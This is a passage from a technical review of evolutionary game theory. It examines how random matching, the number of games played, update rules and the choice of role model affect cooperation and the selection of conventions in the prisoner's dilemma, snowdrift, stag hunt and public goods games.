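The Harmony result looks paradoxical, since a cooperator there earns more than a defector against either kind of partner. At m = 1, however, only two agents have any payoff, so one of them must reproduce. If both cooperate, a cooperator reproduces, whether R is 1 or 1,000. If both defect, a defector reproduces, however little they earned. Payoffs matter only when a cooperator meets a defector, and then the cooperator reproduces with probability S/(S + T). In a large population, the expected change in the share of cooperators is proportional to

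x(1 − x)(T − S) × (−1)/(S + T).

This is negative whenever T exceeds S, as it does in every social dilemma and in this version of Harmony. Two cooperators earn 2 units between them and two defectors earn 0.02, but each pair produces one offspring, so mutual cooperation has no benefit in the model.

*Evolutionary game theory*, a later review by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), gives an approximation for large populations at m = 1. If T exceeds S and the population starts with d defectors, cooperators take over with a probability of about [(S + T)/(2T)]^d. In the Harmony game, this probability is (2/3)^d, so a lone defector has about a one-in-three chance of taking over. With ten defectors, the cooperators' chance is about 1.7%, even if the population starts with hundreds of cooperators.

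Hauert and Miękisz found a similar reduction in a model where k = 1 and each agent's only game is against the competitor it compares itself with. Only S and T matter there too. In the stag hunt example above, the two agents had played against other partners, so R still mattered and noise helped cooperation. The effect of matching noise on cooperation therefore depends on the update rule.

### How many pairs are enough

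Roca and colleagues found that the m needed to restore the standard result depended on the game, with no general rule that the result returned once everyone had had a chance to play, at an m of about N. In the Harmony game, the standard result was back by about m = 10, when four fifths of the agents had not played. In the stag hunt, it took about 100 pairs. In the snowdrift game, ten pairs restored coexistence but with fewer cooperators than usual, and at 100 pairs the share of cooperators was back near 19%.

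The review repeats the Harmony calculation for populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. The switch from defection to cooperation comes at two or three pairs in all of them. A calculation for a large, evenly split population shows why:

| Pairs (m) | Probability that a cooperator reproduces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 49.8% |
| 3 | 54.5% |
| very many | 62.2% |

Cooperators tend to spread when this figure is above 50%. The figure depends on the cooperators' share of the payoffs from all m games, rather than on the size of the population. Even a second pair makes a difference, because a pair of cooperators can then outweigh a mixed pair or a pair of defectors.

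The number that matters in a Moran process is therefore m. Under pairwise imitation it is k, because an agent compares two individual payoffs, and the luck in each depends on how many games that agent played. A full round in a population of 1,000 involves 500 pairs, which is enough for the Moran process in the games above. But each agent still plays only one game, so the snowdrift population whose members copy any higher earner stays near 50% cooperation rather than 67%. Increasing the population size removes the noise in the Moran process but not under pairwise imitation.

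Low values of m are the hardest to defend as a description of real populations. At m = 5 and N = 100, at least 90 agents play no games between strategy changes and have no chance of reproducing. A critic could say that Roca and colleagues had merely shrunk the population to a handful of active players. They addressed this objection by giving every agent a background fitness, a payoff it receives whether or not it plays. When the background was a tenth of the average game payoff, the stag hunt results barely changed. When the two were about equal, the tipping point still shifted noticeably, but less than before. When the background was ten times the average payoff, reproduction was nearly random for every m.

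This answers the objection about inactive agents, but it does not show that it is realistic for strategies to change after only one or five pairs have played. For that, Roca and colleagues appeal to cultural evolution, in which people may change their behaviour almost as often as they interact. Their results are a reason for caution about models in which strategies change very rapidly, but they do not show that the standard theory fails whenever agents meet only a few others.

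In this model, one strategy in the snowdrift game eventually disappears because there is no mutation. With very many pairs, the expected time until this happens grows exponentially with population size. At m = 1, it grows only in proportion to population size, so the two strategies never settle into a lasting balance.

The review also includes a case in which rapid selection may favour costly behaviour. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. After every few games, a copy of the richest agent, possibly with a small mutation, replaces the poorest. Even a population that starts by accepting every offer soon evolves rejection thresholds of around 40% of the sum. In an earlier model by Page and Nowak, in which everyone plays everyone, offers and thresholds fall close to zero if they can evolve separately.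 They stay high in the model with few games between replacements, but Page and Nowak's agents reproduce in proportion to payoff, so the two models differ in their selection rule as well as in the number of games.

### Noise as weaker selection

Under the Fermi rule, noise often has the simpler effect of weakening selection. If β = 1 and a role model's expected payoff is one unit higher than the agent's, the agent copies it with probability 0.73 when there is no noise. If luck adds 3 units to the payoff difference or subtracts 3, with equal probability, the agent copies with probability 0.98 or 0.12, which averages 0.55. Without noise, β would have to be about 0.2 to give the same result.

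*Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, which studies pairwise comparison in finite populations, defines the temperature of selection as the inverse of selection strength. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Stochastic Payoff Evaluation Increases the Temperature of Selection*, let the number of interactions vary at random from agent to agent, so two agents with the same strategy could earn different payoffs. This weakened selection. They derived a simple approximation for the average effect of this variation, with corrections for what the approximation leaves out.

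Hauert and Miękisz note that weaker selection only slows the dynamics in large populations described by the replicator equation. But in a small population with rare mutation, it changes the long-run result. In the earlier public goods example with 20 agents, the population spent 27% of its time in full cooperation. If noise had the same effect as halving β, that figure would rise to 38%, even though cooperation would have gained no advantage.

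Noise is not always equivalent to a lower β, however. In the snowdrift game with one game per agent, it changes the share of cooperators at which the population settles, and the change is larger when selection is strong. The share is 66.5% with β = 0.1, 59% with β = 1 and 50% in the limit of very large β. *Stochastic sampling of interaction partners versus deterministic payoff assignment* (Woelfing and Traulsen, 2009) compares payoffs from a single interaction with payoffs from meeting the whole population. It proves that the two give identical results under weak selection, because the Fermi rule is almost linear when β is small. Under strong selection, a strategy's probability of taking over differs between them.

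How much this matters for people depends on how strongly they respond to payoffs. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) cites an experiment in which the way people changed strategies showed some features of weak selection. If that holds more widely, simulations with strong selection will exaggerate the effect of a few lucky games.

Strong selection does not always make the number of games important, though. Nowak's simulations use a selection strength of 10 in most runs, but changing the number of partners each agent picks, from 1 up to 100, made no discernible difference. His agents play infinitely many rounds with each partner, so the payoff from one partner is an average over rounds and depends on chance only through the partner's strategy. Once most agents have learned to cooperate with one another, that chance probably matters little too. Nowak could therefore use one chosen partner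 per agent and simulate populations of up to 100,000, while earlier simulations, in which everyone met everyone, stopped at 100 or 200.

### Testing each action instead of copying others

Matching noise can sustain cooperation indefinitely when agents learn from their own trials. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) studies a very large population in which a revising agent tries cooperation k times and defection k times, each time against a new random opponent, and then adopts whichever action earned more on average. The payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + g and S = −l, where g is the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector.

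With k = 1, cooperation wins only if the agent meets a cooperator while testing cooperation and a defector while testing defection. This happens with probability x(1 − x). Since revising agents give up their old strategy whatever it was, cooperators also leave at rate x. The balance is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) − x = −x².

Cooperation therefore always declines, though slowly. A population that starts half cooperative still has 10% cooperators after eight units of time.

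Suppose that k is at least 2 and only a small share ε of the population cooperates. A revising agent meets one cooperator during its k tests of cooperation with a probability of about kε. In its tests of defection, it most likely meets only defectors and earns nothing. When testing cooperation, it earns 1 in one game and −l in each of the other k − 1, so cooperation earns more than defection if l is below 1/(k − 1). New cooperators then appear at a rate of kε while old ones leave at a rate of ε, so cooperation grows.

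An agent that tests both actions needs only a lucky meeting with a cooperator to start cooperating, but imitation requires two rare events. A cooperator must first happen to meet another cooperator, and a defector must then happen to pick the first one as its role model. Together these events occur at a rate proportional to ε², far too seldom to replace the cooperators who switch to defection.

The growth stops before half the population cooperates. If both g and l are below 1/(k − 1), cooperation earns more exactly when the tests of cooperation meet more cooperators than the tests of defection do. Both sets of opponents come from the same population, so each is equally likely to contain more cooperators. If they contain the same number, defection wins. The long-run share of cooperators therefore satisfies

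x = ½ × (1 − probability of equal numbers).

For k = 2 this becomes x = 2x(1 − x)³ + x²(1 − x²), which gives 28.2%. Larger samples produce equal numbers less often, so the share rises towards one half:

| Tests of each action (k) | Long-run share of cooperators | Condition on g and l |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | none |
| 2 | 28.2% | both below 1 |
| 3 | 33.2% | both below 1/2 |
| 10 | 41.0% | both below 1/9 |
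| 100 | 47.2% | both below 1/99 |

Arigapudi and colleagues prove that the population reaches these shares from any starting mix of the two actions. The condition becomes stricter as k grows, so the table does not show that more testing always helps cooperation in a given game. In the donation game, g and l both equal c/(b − c), and the condition reduces to k < b/c. With b = 10 and c = 1, cooperation survives for every k from 2 to 9, at shares between 28% and 41%. Once k exceeds 10, a few cooperators can no longer invade a population of defectors. For sufficiently large k, defection takes over from any mixed start because the tests then measure average payoffs accurately.

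For k = 2 and k = 3, the population settles at between 24% and 33% cooperation as long as l is below 1/(k − 1), and g, the temptation to exploit a cooperator, hardly matters. Arigapudi and colleagues compare this with Mengel's 2018 meta-study of 29 laboratory sessions of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation averaged 37%, fell as l rose and did not depend on g.

The agreement on g and l is suggestive, but the model fits the level of cooperation less well. The average of 37% is higher than any level the model produces for k = 2 or 3. The median l in those sessions was 1, and at that value the model with k = 3 predicts universal defection. Players who know the payoffs also have little need to test each action. Arigapudi and colleagues expect a better fit in experiments where players see only what they earn.

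In larger groups, testing each strategy in a single game can be enough to destabilize defection. In the public goods game with groups of five, r = 3 and c = 1, an agent that tests contributing once has four chances to meet another contributor. When contributors are rare, the agent earns 0.2 if it meets one, while its test of defection most likely earns nothing, so contributors at first appear four times as fast as they leave. With two games per test (k = 2), one game with another contributor and one without average −0.1, and universal defection is stable again.

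## Which convention rare mutations select under random matching

When everyone in a stag hunt cooperates, or everyone defects, an agent who switches strategy alone does worse. Both uniform states can therefore last, and economists call such states conventions. Mutations occasionally move the population from one convention to the other, and the long-run result depends on which move is harder. Some models of random matching give the opposite result from models in which everyone faces the average opponent.

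### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In a stag hunt with R = 4, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 2, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 2 each. Cooperation is therefore the payoff-dominant, or efficient, convention.

Defection is the risk-dominant convention because it earns more on average than cooperation, 2.5 compared with 2, against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In general, defection is risk-dominant if T + P exceeds R + S, or equivalently if the tipping point lies above one half. Here the tipping point is two thirds, so cooperators earn more on average only if they make up more than two thirds of the population.

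Payoff dominance and risk dominance often agree. Suppose two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and mismatched players earn nothing. Cooperation is then both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. The criteria conflict when mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection, but cooperating with a defector pays much less than defecting would.

### Counting mutations when everyone faces the average opponent

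Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) showed in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* that rare mutation selects the risk-dominant convention in large populations. In each period of their model, every agent plays every other agent, the strategy with the higher average payoff becomes more common, and each agent then switches strategy with a small probability μ. In the calculations below, all agents adopt the better strategy at once.

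If nine of twelve agents cooperate, the cooperators earn 2.91 on average and the defectors earn 2.82, so everyone cooperates in the next period. If only eight cooperate, the cooperators earn 2.55 and the defectors earn 2.73, so everyone defects. Leaving full defection therefore takes nine simultaneous mutations, which have a probability of order μ⁹ in one period. Leaving full cooperation takes only four, with a probability of order μ⁴.

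Crossings in the two directions must balance in the long run, so the ratio of the time the population spends in cooperation to the time it spends in defection is proportional to μ⁹/μ⁴ = μ⁵. This ratio goes to zero with μ, so only defection is stochastically stable. Even at μ = 0.01, the population spends less than a ten-billionth of its time in cooperation.

The result of this count depends on the assumption that agents mutate equally often under both conventions. Suppose instead that agents who earn 4 are content and mutate only at rate μ³, while agents who earn 2 mutate at rate μ. The four mutations needed to end cooperation then have probability of order μ¹², while the nine needed to end defection still have probability of order μ⁹. Cooperation is now less likely to end than defection, so rare mutations select cooperation.

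### One random pairing per period

Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996), in *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, changed how agents meet. Agents pair up at random, play once, and compare the average payoffs that the two strategies actually earned in that round of matches. As the mutation rate goes to zero, the population now settles on the efficient convention, even if the other convention is risk-dominant.

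Two mutants can be enough to convert a population of defectors to cooperation. If two agents switch to cooperation and happen to meet, they earn 4 each while all the defectors earn 2, so everyone copies the cooperators. The two mutants meet with probability 1/(N − 1), which is small but does not depend on μ. One mutant is never enough, because a lone cooperator always meets a defector and earns nothing.

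Lucky matching does not help a few defectors in the same way. A defector among cooperators earns at most 3, less than the 4 that each cooperator earns when paired with another. Defectors can earn more than the average cooperator only if there are enough of them to lower that average below 3. If y defectors in a population of N are each paired with a cooperator, the cooperators average 4(N − 2y)/(N − y), which is below 3 only if y exceeds N/5. The number of mutations needed to leave cooperation therefore grows with the population, while the number needed to leave defection stays at two.

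| Population size N | Average opponent: mutations to leave defection | Average opponent: mutations to leave cooperation | One pairing: mutations to leave defection | One pairing: mutations to leave cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 20 | 15 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 68 | 33 | 2 | 21 |

With one pairing per period, defection is still the stable convention for four agents, and cooperation is the stable one for twelve or more. With six or eight agents, leaving either convention takes two mutations, so both are stochastically stable. However, two cooperators among defectors succeed only if they are paired with each other, while two defectors among cooperators succeed only if they are paired separately, which is far more likely. The population therefore spends only 20% of its time in cooperation with six agents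 and 14% with eight. With ten agents, two defectors can tie with the cooperators, so the number of mutations needed to leave cooperation depends on what agents do after a tie.

Miękisz, in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, pointed out this dependence on population size. The proof by Robson and Vega-Redondo requires a large enough population, and he showed that the risk-dominant convention wins if

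N < (2R − T − S)/(R − T).

Under this condition, a single defector earns more than the cooperators' average. In the example, the limit on population size is 5. The limit grows without bound as T approaches R, because a defector matched with a cooperator then earns almost as much as a cooperator matched with another cooperator. With T = 3.9 the limit is 41, so a simulation with 40 agents would settle on defection.

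Robson and Vega-Redondo also found that their process reaches the efficient convention relatively quickly. With 100 agents and μ = 0.001, a population of defectors takes about 20,000 periods on average to switch to cooperation. If everyone faces the average opponent, a population that starts out cooperating needs 33 simultaneous mutations to reach the risk-dominant convention. At the same mutation rate, this would take more than 10⁷⁰ periods, so the population's starting point would matter more than its stochastically stable state over any realistic stretch of time.

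### Large populations that revise one agent at a time

A lucky meeting between two mutants has such a large effect because everyone revises after it. Suppose instead that only one agent revises in each period, adopting the strategy with the higher average payoff but making a mistake with probability μ. After the two cooperators meet, one more agent switches to cooperation, and the population pairs up again. The three cooperators need another favourable pairing to gain a fourth, and many more to reach two thirds of the population.

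If μ goes to zero in a population of fixed size, the low probability of a run of lucky pairings doesn't affect which convention is stable, because that probability is still positive and sufficiently rare mistakes are even less likely. Miękisz proved that the result is different if μ is small but fixed and the population grows. Once the population exceeds some size that depends on μ, almost all agents play the risk-dominant strategy almost all the time.

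As the population grows, the share of mixed pairs gets closer to its expected value, and the matching noise disappears. With 100 agents, of whom 30 cooperate, cooperators earn more on average than defectors in about 0.3% of random matchings. If μ = 0.01, a revising defector is about three times as likely to switch by mistake as because of a lucky matching. With 1,000 agents and the same share of cooperators, such a matching occurs less than once in a billion periods. In practice, the population then leaves either convention only through a run of mistakes, as in the model with average opponents, and the run needed is shorter from cooperation to defection than in the other direction.

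Miękisz compared this with a version in which all agents revise together, where cooperation remains the long-run result in large populations at small fixed mutation rates. Changing how many agents revise at once can therefore lead to opposite conventions, even with the same game, random pairs and mutation rate.

He also considered a version in which each agent has an independent chance of revising in every period. His proof that defection wins in large populations requires this chance to be below μ/N³. With 100 agents and μ = 0.01, each agent would revise less than once every hundred million periods on average, which is almost the same as letting agents revise one at a time. The proof does not cover the case where, say, a tenth of the population revises in each period, as in many simulations.

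### Why the order of limits matters

Robson and Vega-Redondo found that their result holds for any finite number of rounds per period, so the two models differ even if agents pair up many times before they revise. Rare mutations select the risk-dominant convention only if the number of rounds is infinite.

*Random matching in adaptive dynamics* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2009) traced this to whether the mutation rate μ or the probability of an unrepresentative set of pairings goes to zero first. If μ stays fixed while the number of rounds grows, the stationary distribution approaches that of the model with average opponents, except for special payoffs that produce ties. If μ goes to zero first, unrepresentative pairings remain possible at every finite number of rounds and eventually become more likely than any long series of mutations.

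The example with twelve agents shows how small μ has to be. Two cooperators who meet in a share f of the rounds average a payoff of 4f, and the defectors average 2.2 − 0.2f. The cooperators do better than the defectors only if they meet in more than 52% of the rounds, but on average they meet in one round out of eleven.

| Rounds per period | Probability that two cooperators outperform ten defectors | Mutation rate below which cooperation prevails more than half the time |
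|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | about 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.0086% | about 0.00006 |
| 100 | about 7 × 10⁻²⁹ | about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ |

At μ = 0.01, the population spends about 80% of its time in cooperation when there is one round per period, but only about 0.5% when there are ten. Cooperation is stochastically stable in both cases, and also with 100 rounds, but with 100 rounds it would predominate only at mutation rates around 10⁻²⁸, which no real population or simulation has. A claim that random matching selects the efficient convention should therefore include the mutation rate and the number of rounds per period.

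Ellison and colleagues also describe the difference in terms of basins of attraction. A convention's basin is the set of states from which the population is certain to reach that convention if nobody mutates. With average opponents, twelve agents are certain to end up defecting if at most eight cooperate at the start, and cooperating if at least nine do. With any finite number of rounds, defection is certain only if at most one agent cooperates at the start, and cooperation only if at least ten do. Starting from two to nine cooperators, either outcome is possible. More rounds make one of the two much less likely but never impossible, so the basins are the same with a million rounds as with one. Mutation counting depends only on which outcomes are possible, so it doesn't reflect the effect of the additional rounds.

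Simulations at ordinary mutation rates suggest that the number of interactions has a gradual effect. For *When are efficient conventions selected in networks?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Farolfi (2021) ran about 1.12 million simulations, with 20 to 60 agents arranged in a circle and mutation rates between 1% and 10%. The agents played a coordination game with R = 1, S = 0, T = 0.5 and P = 0.7, and copied the best performer they could see. In each period, they played either everyone within a certain distance or a random selection of those neighbours.

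The efficient convention prevailed more often when agents played fewer neighbours, chosen at random, than when they played everyone within reach. Random selection raised its share from 26% to 52% of the time among agents who could see no further than their potential partners, and from 64% to 86% among agents who could see further. These percentages exclude periods in which the agents were not all using the same strategy.

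The simulations do not settle the dispute about the number of agents who revise together. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found no difference between simultaneous revision and revision with some inertia, but in their runs each agent had at most a 10% chance of sitting out a period. Nearly everyone therefore revised together, unlike in the one-at-a-time revision that Miękisz studied. The results also still depended partly on the starting strategies after 200,000 periods. The efficient convention prevailed 74% of the time if most agents started with the efficient strategy, and 37% if most started with the other.

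### Imitation rules for which the order does not matter

The discrepancy depends on agents always adopting the better-performing strategy. Under this rule, a lone cooperator among defectors can never spread, and neither can a lone defector among cooperators if the population is large enough. The result therefore depends on how many mutants are needed before lucky matches can help them spread.

Ellison and colleagues proved that the two limits can be taken in either order for a class of smooth imitation rules. The class has three main requirements:

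- Without mutation, agents only copy strategies that are present, and the population eventually becomes uniform.
- The probability of each change in the population varies continuously with the payoffs that agents earn.
- Mutants that arrive one at a time have a positive chance of taking over, so that the population can move between its uniform states.

The Moran process and pairwise comparison with the Fermi function both meet these requirements. One mutation is then enough to leave either convention, with or without matching noise. Since both conventions take the same number of mutations to leave, which one is selected depends on how likely each mutant is to take over. A little matching noise changes those probabilities only slightly.

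Smoothness near a tie is not enough to remove the original difference in mutation counts between finitely and infinitely many rounds. Ellison and colleagues give an example in which agents respond gradually to payoff differences smaller than some δ, but always adopt the better strategy when the difference is larger. A lone cooperator among defectors trails by more than δ, so the gradual part of the rule does not help it. Two cooperators can still succeed with finitely many rounds but not with infinitely many.

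For the Fermi rule, the calculation used earlier for public goods games gives the long-run result. If agents compare payoffs averaged over the whole population, the time spent in cooperation divided by the time spent in defection is

e^(β[N(R + S − T − P)/2 − (R − P)]).

In the example the exponent is −β(N/2 + 2). With β = 0.1, a population of twelve agents spends 31% of its time in cooperation, and a population of 100 spends about 0.5%. The term that grows with N is positive if cooperation is risk-dominant and negative if defection is, so here too large populations spend most of their time in the risk-dominant convention. When selection is weak and the population is small, the difference in time between the two conventions is moderate. If agents compared the payoffs of single games instead, the 31% for twelve agents would barely change, because selection is weak at β = 0.1.

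### Comparing individuals with k partners

Robson and Vega-Redondo's agents compare the average payoffs of strategies, so they need to know how everyone did. In Hauert and Miękisz's stag hunt, each agent has k random partners, and a revising agent compares its own payoff with that of one other agent and nearly always chooses the strategy of whoever earned more. A shared stag is worth 1 to each hunter and a hare is worth a, whatever the partner does, so hunting stag is risk-dominant if a is below one half.

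Their theorem says that cooperation is the stochastically stable convention if

a < the largest value of min{(i − 1)/k, 1 − i/k} for i = 1, …, k,

and that defection is if

a > the smallest value of max{(i − 1)/k, 1 − i/k} for i = 1, …, k.

The fractions come from the luckiest draw for each side. Among i cooperators, the luckiest one meets all i − 1 others and averages (i − 1)/k. Among i defectors, the most favourable comparison is with a cooperator who met all of them and averages only 1 − i/k. A defector always earns a. For k = 4 this gives the following counts:

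| Value of a hare (a) | Cooperators needed before luck can help them | Defectors needed before luck can help them | Stochastically stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/4 | 2 | 4 | cooperation |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 3 | 3 | both |
| 1/2 to 3/4 | 4 | 2 | defection |
| above 3/4 | 5 | 1 | defection |

Random matching therefore does not help cooperation here when hares are valuable. One cooperator's bad luck averaged out when whole strategies were compared, but when individuals compare themselves, an unlucky cooperator can switch, and a fixed number of defectors is enough to start a decline in cooperation however large the population is.

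In the middle range of a, the equal counts again do not reliably indicate how often each convention occurs. According to Hauert and Miękisz, the probability of a draw that lets three cooperators become four is of order 1/N². For three defectors to become four, the probability is of order 1/N³, because a single cooperator must have met all three. In simulations with 100 agents and an error rate of 0.001, cooperation prevailed throughout the range below one half, as risk dominance predicts. The even split appeared only when agents always played against the competitor they compared themselves with.

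Hauert and Miękisz call the limit of vanishing noise "fickle" and doubt its value for modelling. Their simulations support this doubt, since the theorem allows both conventions where the simulated population settled on one. For a simulation with a known population size and mutation rate, computing or simulating the stationary distribution at those values is safer than relying on the limit.

### The prisoner's dilemma

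None of these results implies that cooperation persists in the prisoner's dilemma, where Hauert and Miękisz find that defection is the stochastically stable state however agents sample their partners.

Robson and Vega-Redondo's mechanism can move a population from defection to cooperation in this game. In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, two cooperators who meet among defectors earn 1 each while everyone else earns nothing, so the whole population switches to cooperation. But the next mutant to defect earns 2, more than the cooperators' average in every possible pairing, and the whole population switches back. The population therefore needs two mutations to leave defection but only one to leave cooperation. If the mutation rate μ is low enough that more than one mutant per period is unusual, a population of any size spends about μ/2 of its time in cooperation, or about 0.5% at μ = 0.01.

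## Who is imitated: a group member or anyone in the population

In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, two cooperators who met by luck could convert the whole population because every agent saw their high payoffs. If each agent sees only its own partner's payoff, these lucky meetings no longer help cooperation spread. The two cooperators see only each other, and most defectors see only other defectors. Agents can compare the two strategies only in a mixed pair, where the defector has earned more.

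Modellers choose separately which agents an agent plays with and which agents it compares itself with. The replicator equation assumes that these two sets are unrelated, but in many simulations they overlap.

### Copying groupmates

In a linear public goods game, a defector always earns c more than the cooperators in its own group, so cooperation declines at any value of r if agents copy only groupmates. In the earlier example with r = 6 and groups of five, cooperation disappears under this rule but spreads if agents compare themselves with anyone in the population, because cooperators earn more on average.

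Many real comparisons probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a revising agent looks at a groupmate with probability q and at a random member of a very large population otherwise, and copies with a probability that is linear in the payoff difference. The average gap between cooperators and defectors in these comparisons is

(1 − q)(rc/n − c) − qc = c[(1 − q)r/n − 1].

Cooperation spreads only if r exceeds n/(1 − q), where n is the group size and q is the probability that an agent chooses whom to imitate from its own group rather than from the whole population. For groups of five, the threshold is 5 when q = 0, 10 when q = 0.5, and 50 when q = 0.9.

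*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) includes a similar mixture in a model with fixed groups and notes that the dynamics depend sensitively on how individuals choose whom to compare themselves with.

### When competitors also play each other

Hauert and Miękisz worked out the effect of this overlap for two-player games. A cooperator and a defector compare average payoffs from k games each. One of those games was against each other, and the other k − 1 were against random members of a very large population. The cooperator earned S in their shared game and the defector earned T, so the gap between them is

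[(k − 1)(πC − πD) + S − T] / k,

where πC and πD are the usual averages against random partners. In the donation game, πC − πD is −c and S − T is −c − b. The gap is therefore −c − b/k, compared with −c if the two had not met. The extra b/k is the cooperator's gift to its own competitor.

The same formula gives the public goods result. Cooperating in a group of n is equivalent to cooperating in n − 1 donation games, one with each groupmate, with a benefit of rc/n per game and a total cost of c − rc/n across all the games. A cooperator earns c less than a defecting groupmate, because it pays that total cost and the groupmate gains rc/n from it.

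In the snowdrift game, a cooperator earns b − c and a defector earns b when they meet, so S − T is −c. Setting the gap to zero gives the long-run share of cooperators,

x = 1 − [(k + 1)/(k − 1)] × c/(2b − c).

If c is half of b, the fraction c/(2b − c) is one third. With k = 4, the share of cooperators falls from 0.67 to 1 − (5/3)(1/3) = 0.44. Cooperation disappears once c/b exceeds 0.75, because even a lone cooperator then earns less than its competitor. The cooperator earns 4(b − c) from shovelling in all four games, while the competitor earns b from the one game in which the cooperator shovelled for it.

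The effect is strongest when agents play few games. The table uses the payoffs from the start of the report, with b = 2 and c = 1 in the donation game, b = 4 and c = 2 in the snowdrift game, and a tipping point of 60% in the standard stag hunt.

| Games per agent (k), one of them against the competitor | Donation game: cooperator's payoff minus defector's | Snowdrift: long-run share of cooperators | Stag hunt: tipping point |
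|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0% | none, hare hunters take over |
| 2 | −2 | 0% | none, hare hunters take over |
| 3 | −1.67 | 33% | 90% |
| 4 | −1.5 | 44% | 80% |
| 10 | −1.2 | 59% | 67% |
| very many | −1 | 67% | 60% |

The overlap only speeds up the decline of cooperation in the donation game, but it can change the outcome in the other two games. Hauert and Miękisz confirmed the snowdrift results in simulations of 10,000 agents playing four games each under weak selection.

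Under very strong selection, the share of cooperators in the snowdrift game falls in steps as the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b rises. With 100 agents playing four games each, the drops occur at c/b of roughly 0.33, 0.57 and 0.75 if competitors play each other, and at roughly 0.40, 0.67 and 0.86 if they need not play each other. Each drop occurs where cooperators start to lose a common type of comparison, such as one in which both competitors have met one other cooperator.

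### What this means for simulations

The simplest way to program a random-matching model is to pair the agents, let them play, and let each compare itself with its partner (the k = 1 row of the table). Choosing the partner as role model destroys cooperation in the snowdrift game, but a modeller might mistakenly attribute this to random pairing. Drawing the role model separately from the whole population, as in the basic algorithm, removes nearly all of the effect.

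The small remaining effect is the finite-population penalty described earlier. If an agent has k distinct partners among the N − 1 others, a random role model is one of them with probability k/(N − 1). When that happens in the donation game, a cooperator loses b/k, so the average extra loss is b/(N − 1) for any k. With 1,000 agents and b = 2, the average extra loss is about 0.002.

Readers can't tell from the term "random matching" which version a paper uses. According to Hauert and Miękisz, random-matching models include the competitor among the partners by default, because they are modelled on the structure of a network. At each step, every agent gets k neighbours, plays all of them and compares itself with one of them, and then the population is reshuffled. The same overlap between partners and competitors helps explain why birth-death and death-birth updating, two ways of replacing agents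 on a network, lead to different results.

There is also some laboratory evidence that the choice of role model matters. *Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003) examines why theories of imitation make such different predictions about competing firms, and concludes that the differences come from whom the firms observe rather than from the rule they use for copying. If firms copy the most successful competitor in their own market, they expand production until the market is fully competitive. If they copy similar firms in other markets, as in Schlag's model, they stop at the less competitive Cournot–Nash equilibrium.

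In the experiment, some participants could see only the opponents in their own group, while others could see only players in other groups. The theory predicted the differences between these treatments well. The experiment tested market competition rather than public goods, but the logic is similar because a firm that produces more can earn more than its rivals while lowering everyone's profits.

### Local payoffs and global copying

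Cooperative groups have the best chance of being imitated when groups are fixed and their members can copy anyone in the population. Artiges, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues studied this case in *Replicator population dynamics of group (n-agent) interactions* (2019). They divided the population into groups of equal size, each playing its own public goods game. After every game, each agent compares its earnings with those of a random agent from any group. If the other agent earned more, the first agent copies it with a probability proportional to the difference.

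With a single group, everyone ends up defecting. With two or more, cooperation can last if at least one group is fully cooperative. Take two large groups with r = 4 and c = 1. Everyone in the fully cooperative group earns r − 1 = 3. If a share p of the other group cooperates, its defectors earn 4p and its cooperators earn 4p − 1. Two flows then balance in the mixed group:

- Defectors copy members of the cooperative group at a rate proportional to (1 − p)(3 − 4p).
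- Cooperators copy defectors in their own group at a rate proportional to p(1 − p).

The flows are equal at p = 0.6, or (r − 1)/(r + 1) in general. At that point, 80% of agents across both groups cooperate, although each agent gets back less from its own contribution than it puts in. With more mixed groups, there are more defectors to copy. If only one of six groups is fully cooperative and r = 6, the mixed groups settle at 45% cooperation.

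This cooperation can collapse if the share of cooperators in the mixed group rises above 1 − 1/r, or 75% in the two-group example. The mixed group's defectors then earn more than the members of the fully cooperative group, who may start to copy them. Once defectors appear in the cooperative group, they earn more than the cooperators around them, and both groups decline towards full defection. Artiges and colleagues found that the share of cooperators in a group of n fluctuates by about 1/(2√n). This is 16 percentage points in groups of ten, enough to raise the share from 60% to above 75%, but less than 2 points in groups of 1,000.

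The model also has no mutation. A single mutant defector in the fully cooperative group would earn r(n − 1)/n, which is more than r − 1 whenever r is smaller than n. Others would then copy it, and the group would begin to decline. Large groups protect the cooperative group from fluctuations elsewhere but not from its own mutants, so the model explains only how cooperation can persist for a while without regular mutation.

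### In-group and out-group imitation

Agents may also copy mostly members of their own group and occasionally outsiders. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* uses such a model and suggests that people sometimes copy members of another group because those members seem healthier or wealthier. Out-group comparisons are so rare in this model that a new strategy either takes over a group or disappears from it before the next such comparison.

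Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, gave in-group and out-group imitation separate selection strengths, β_in and β_out. Their agents play only members of their own group, so they never play the out-group members they imitate. Mutations are much rarer than out-group imitation, which is much rarer than in-group imitation.

Their general condition can be applied to unconditional cooperators and defectors in the donation game. With G groups of n agents, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a lone defector if

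β_out (1 − 1/G)(b − c) > β_in [(n − 1)c + b].

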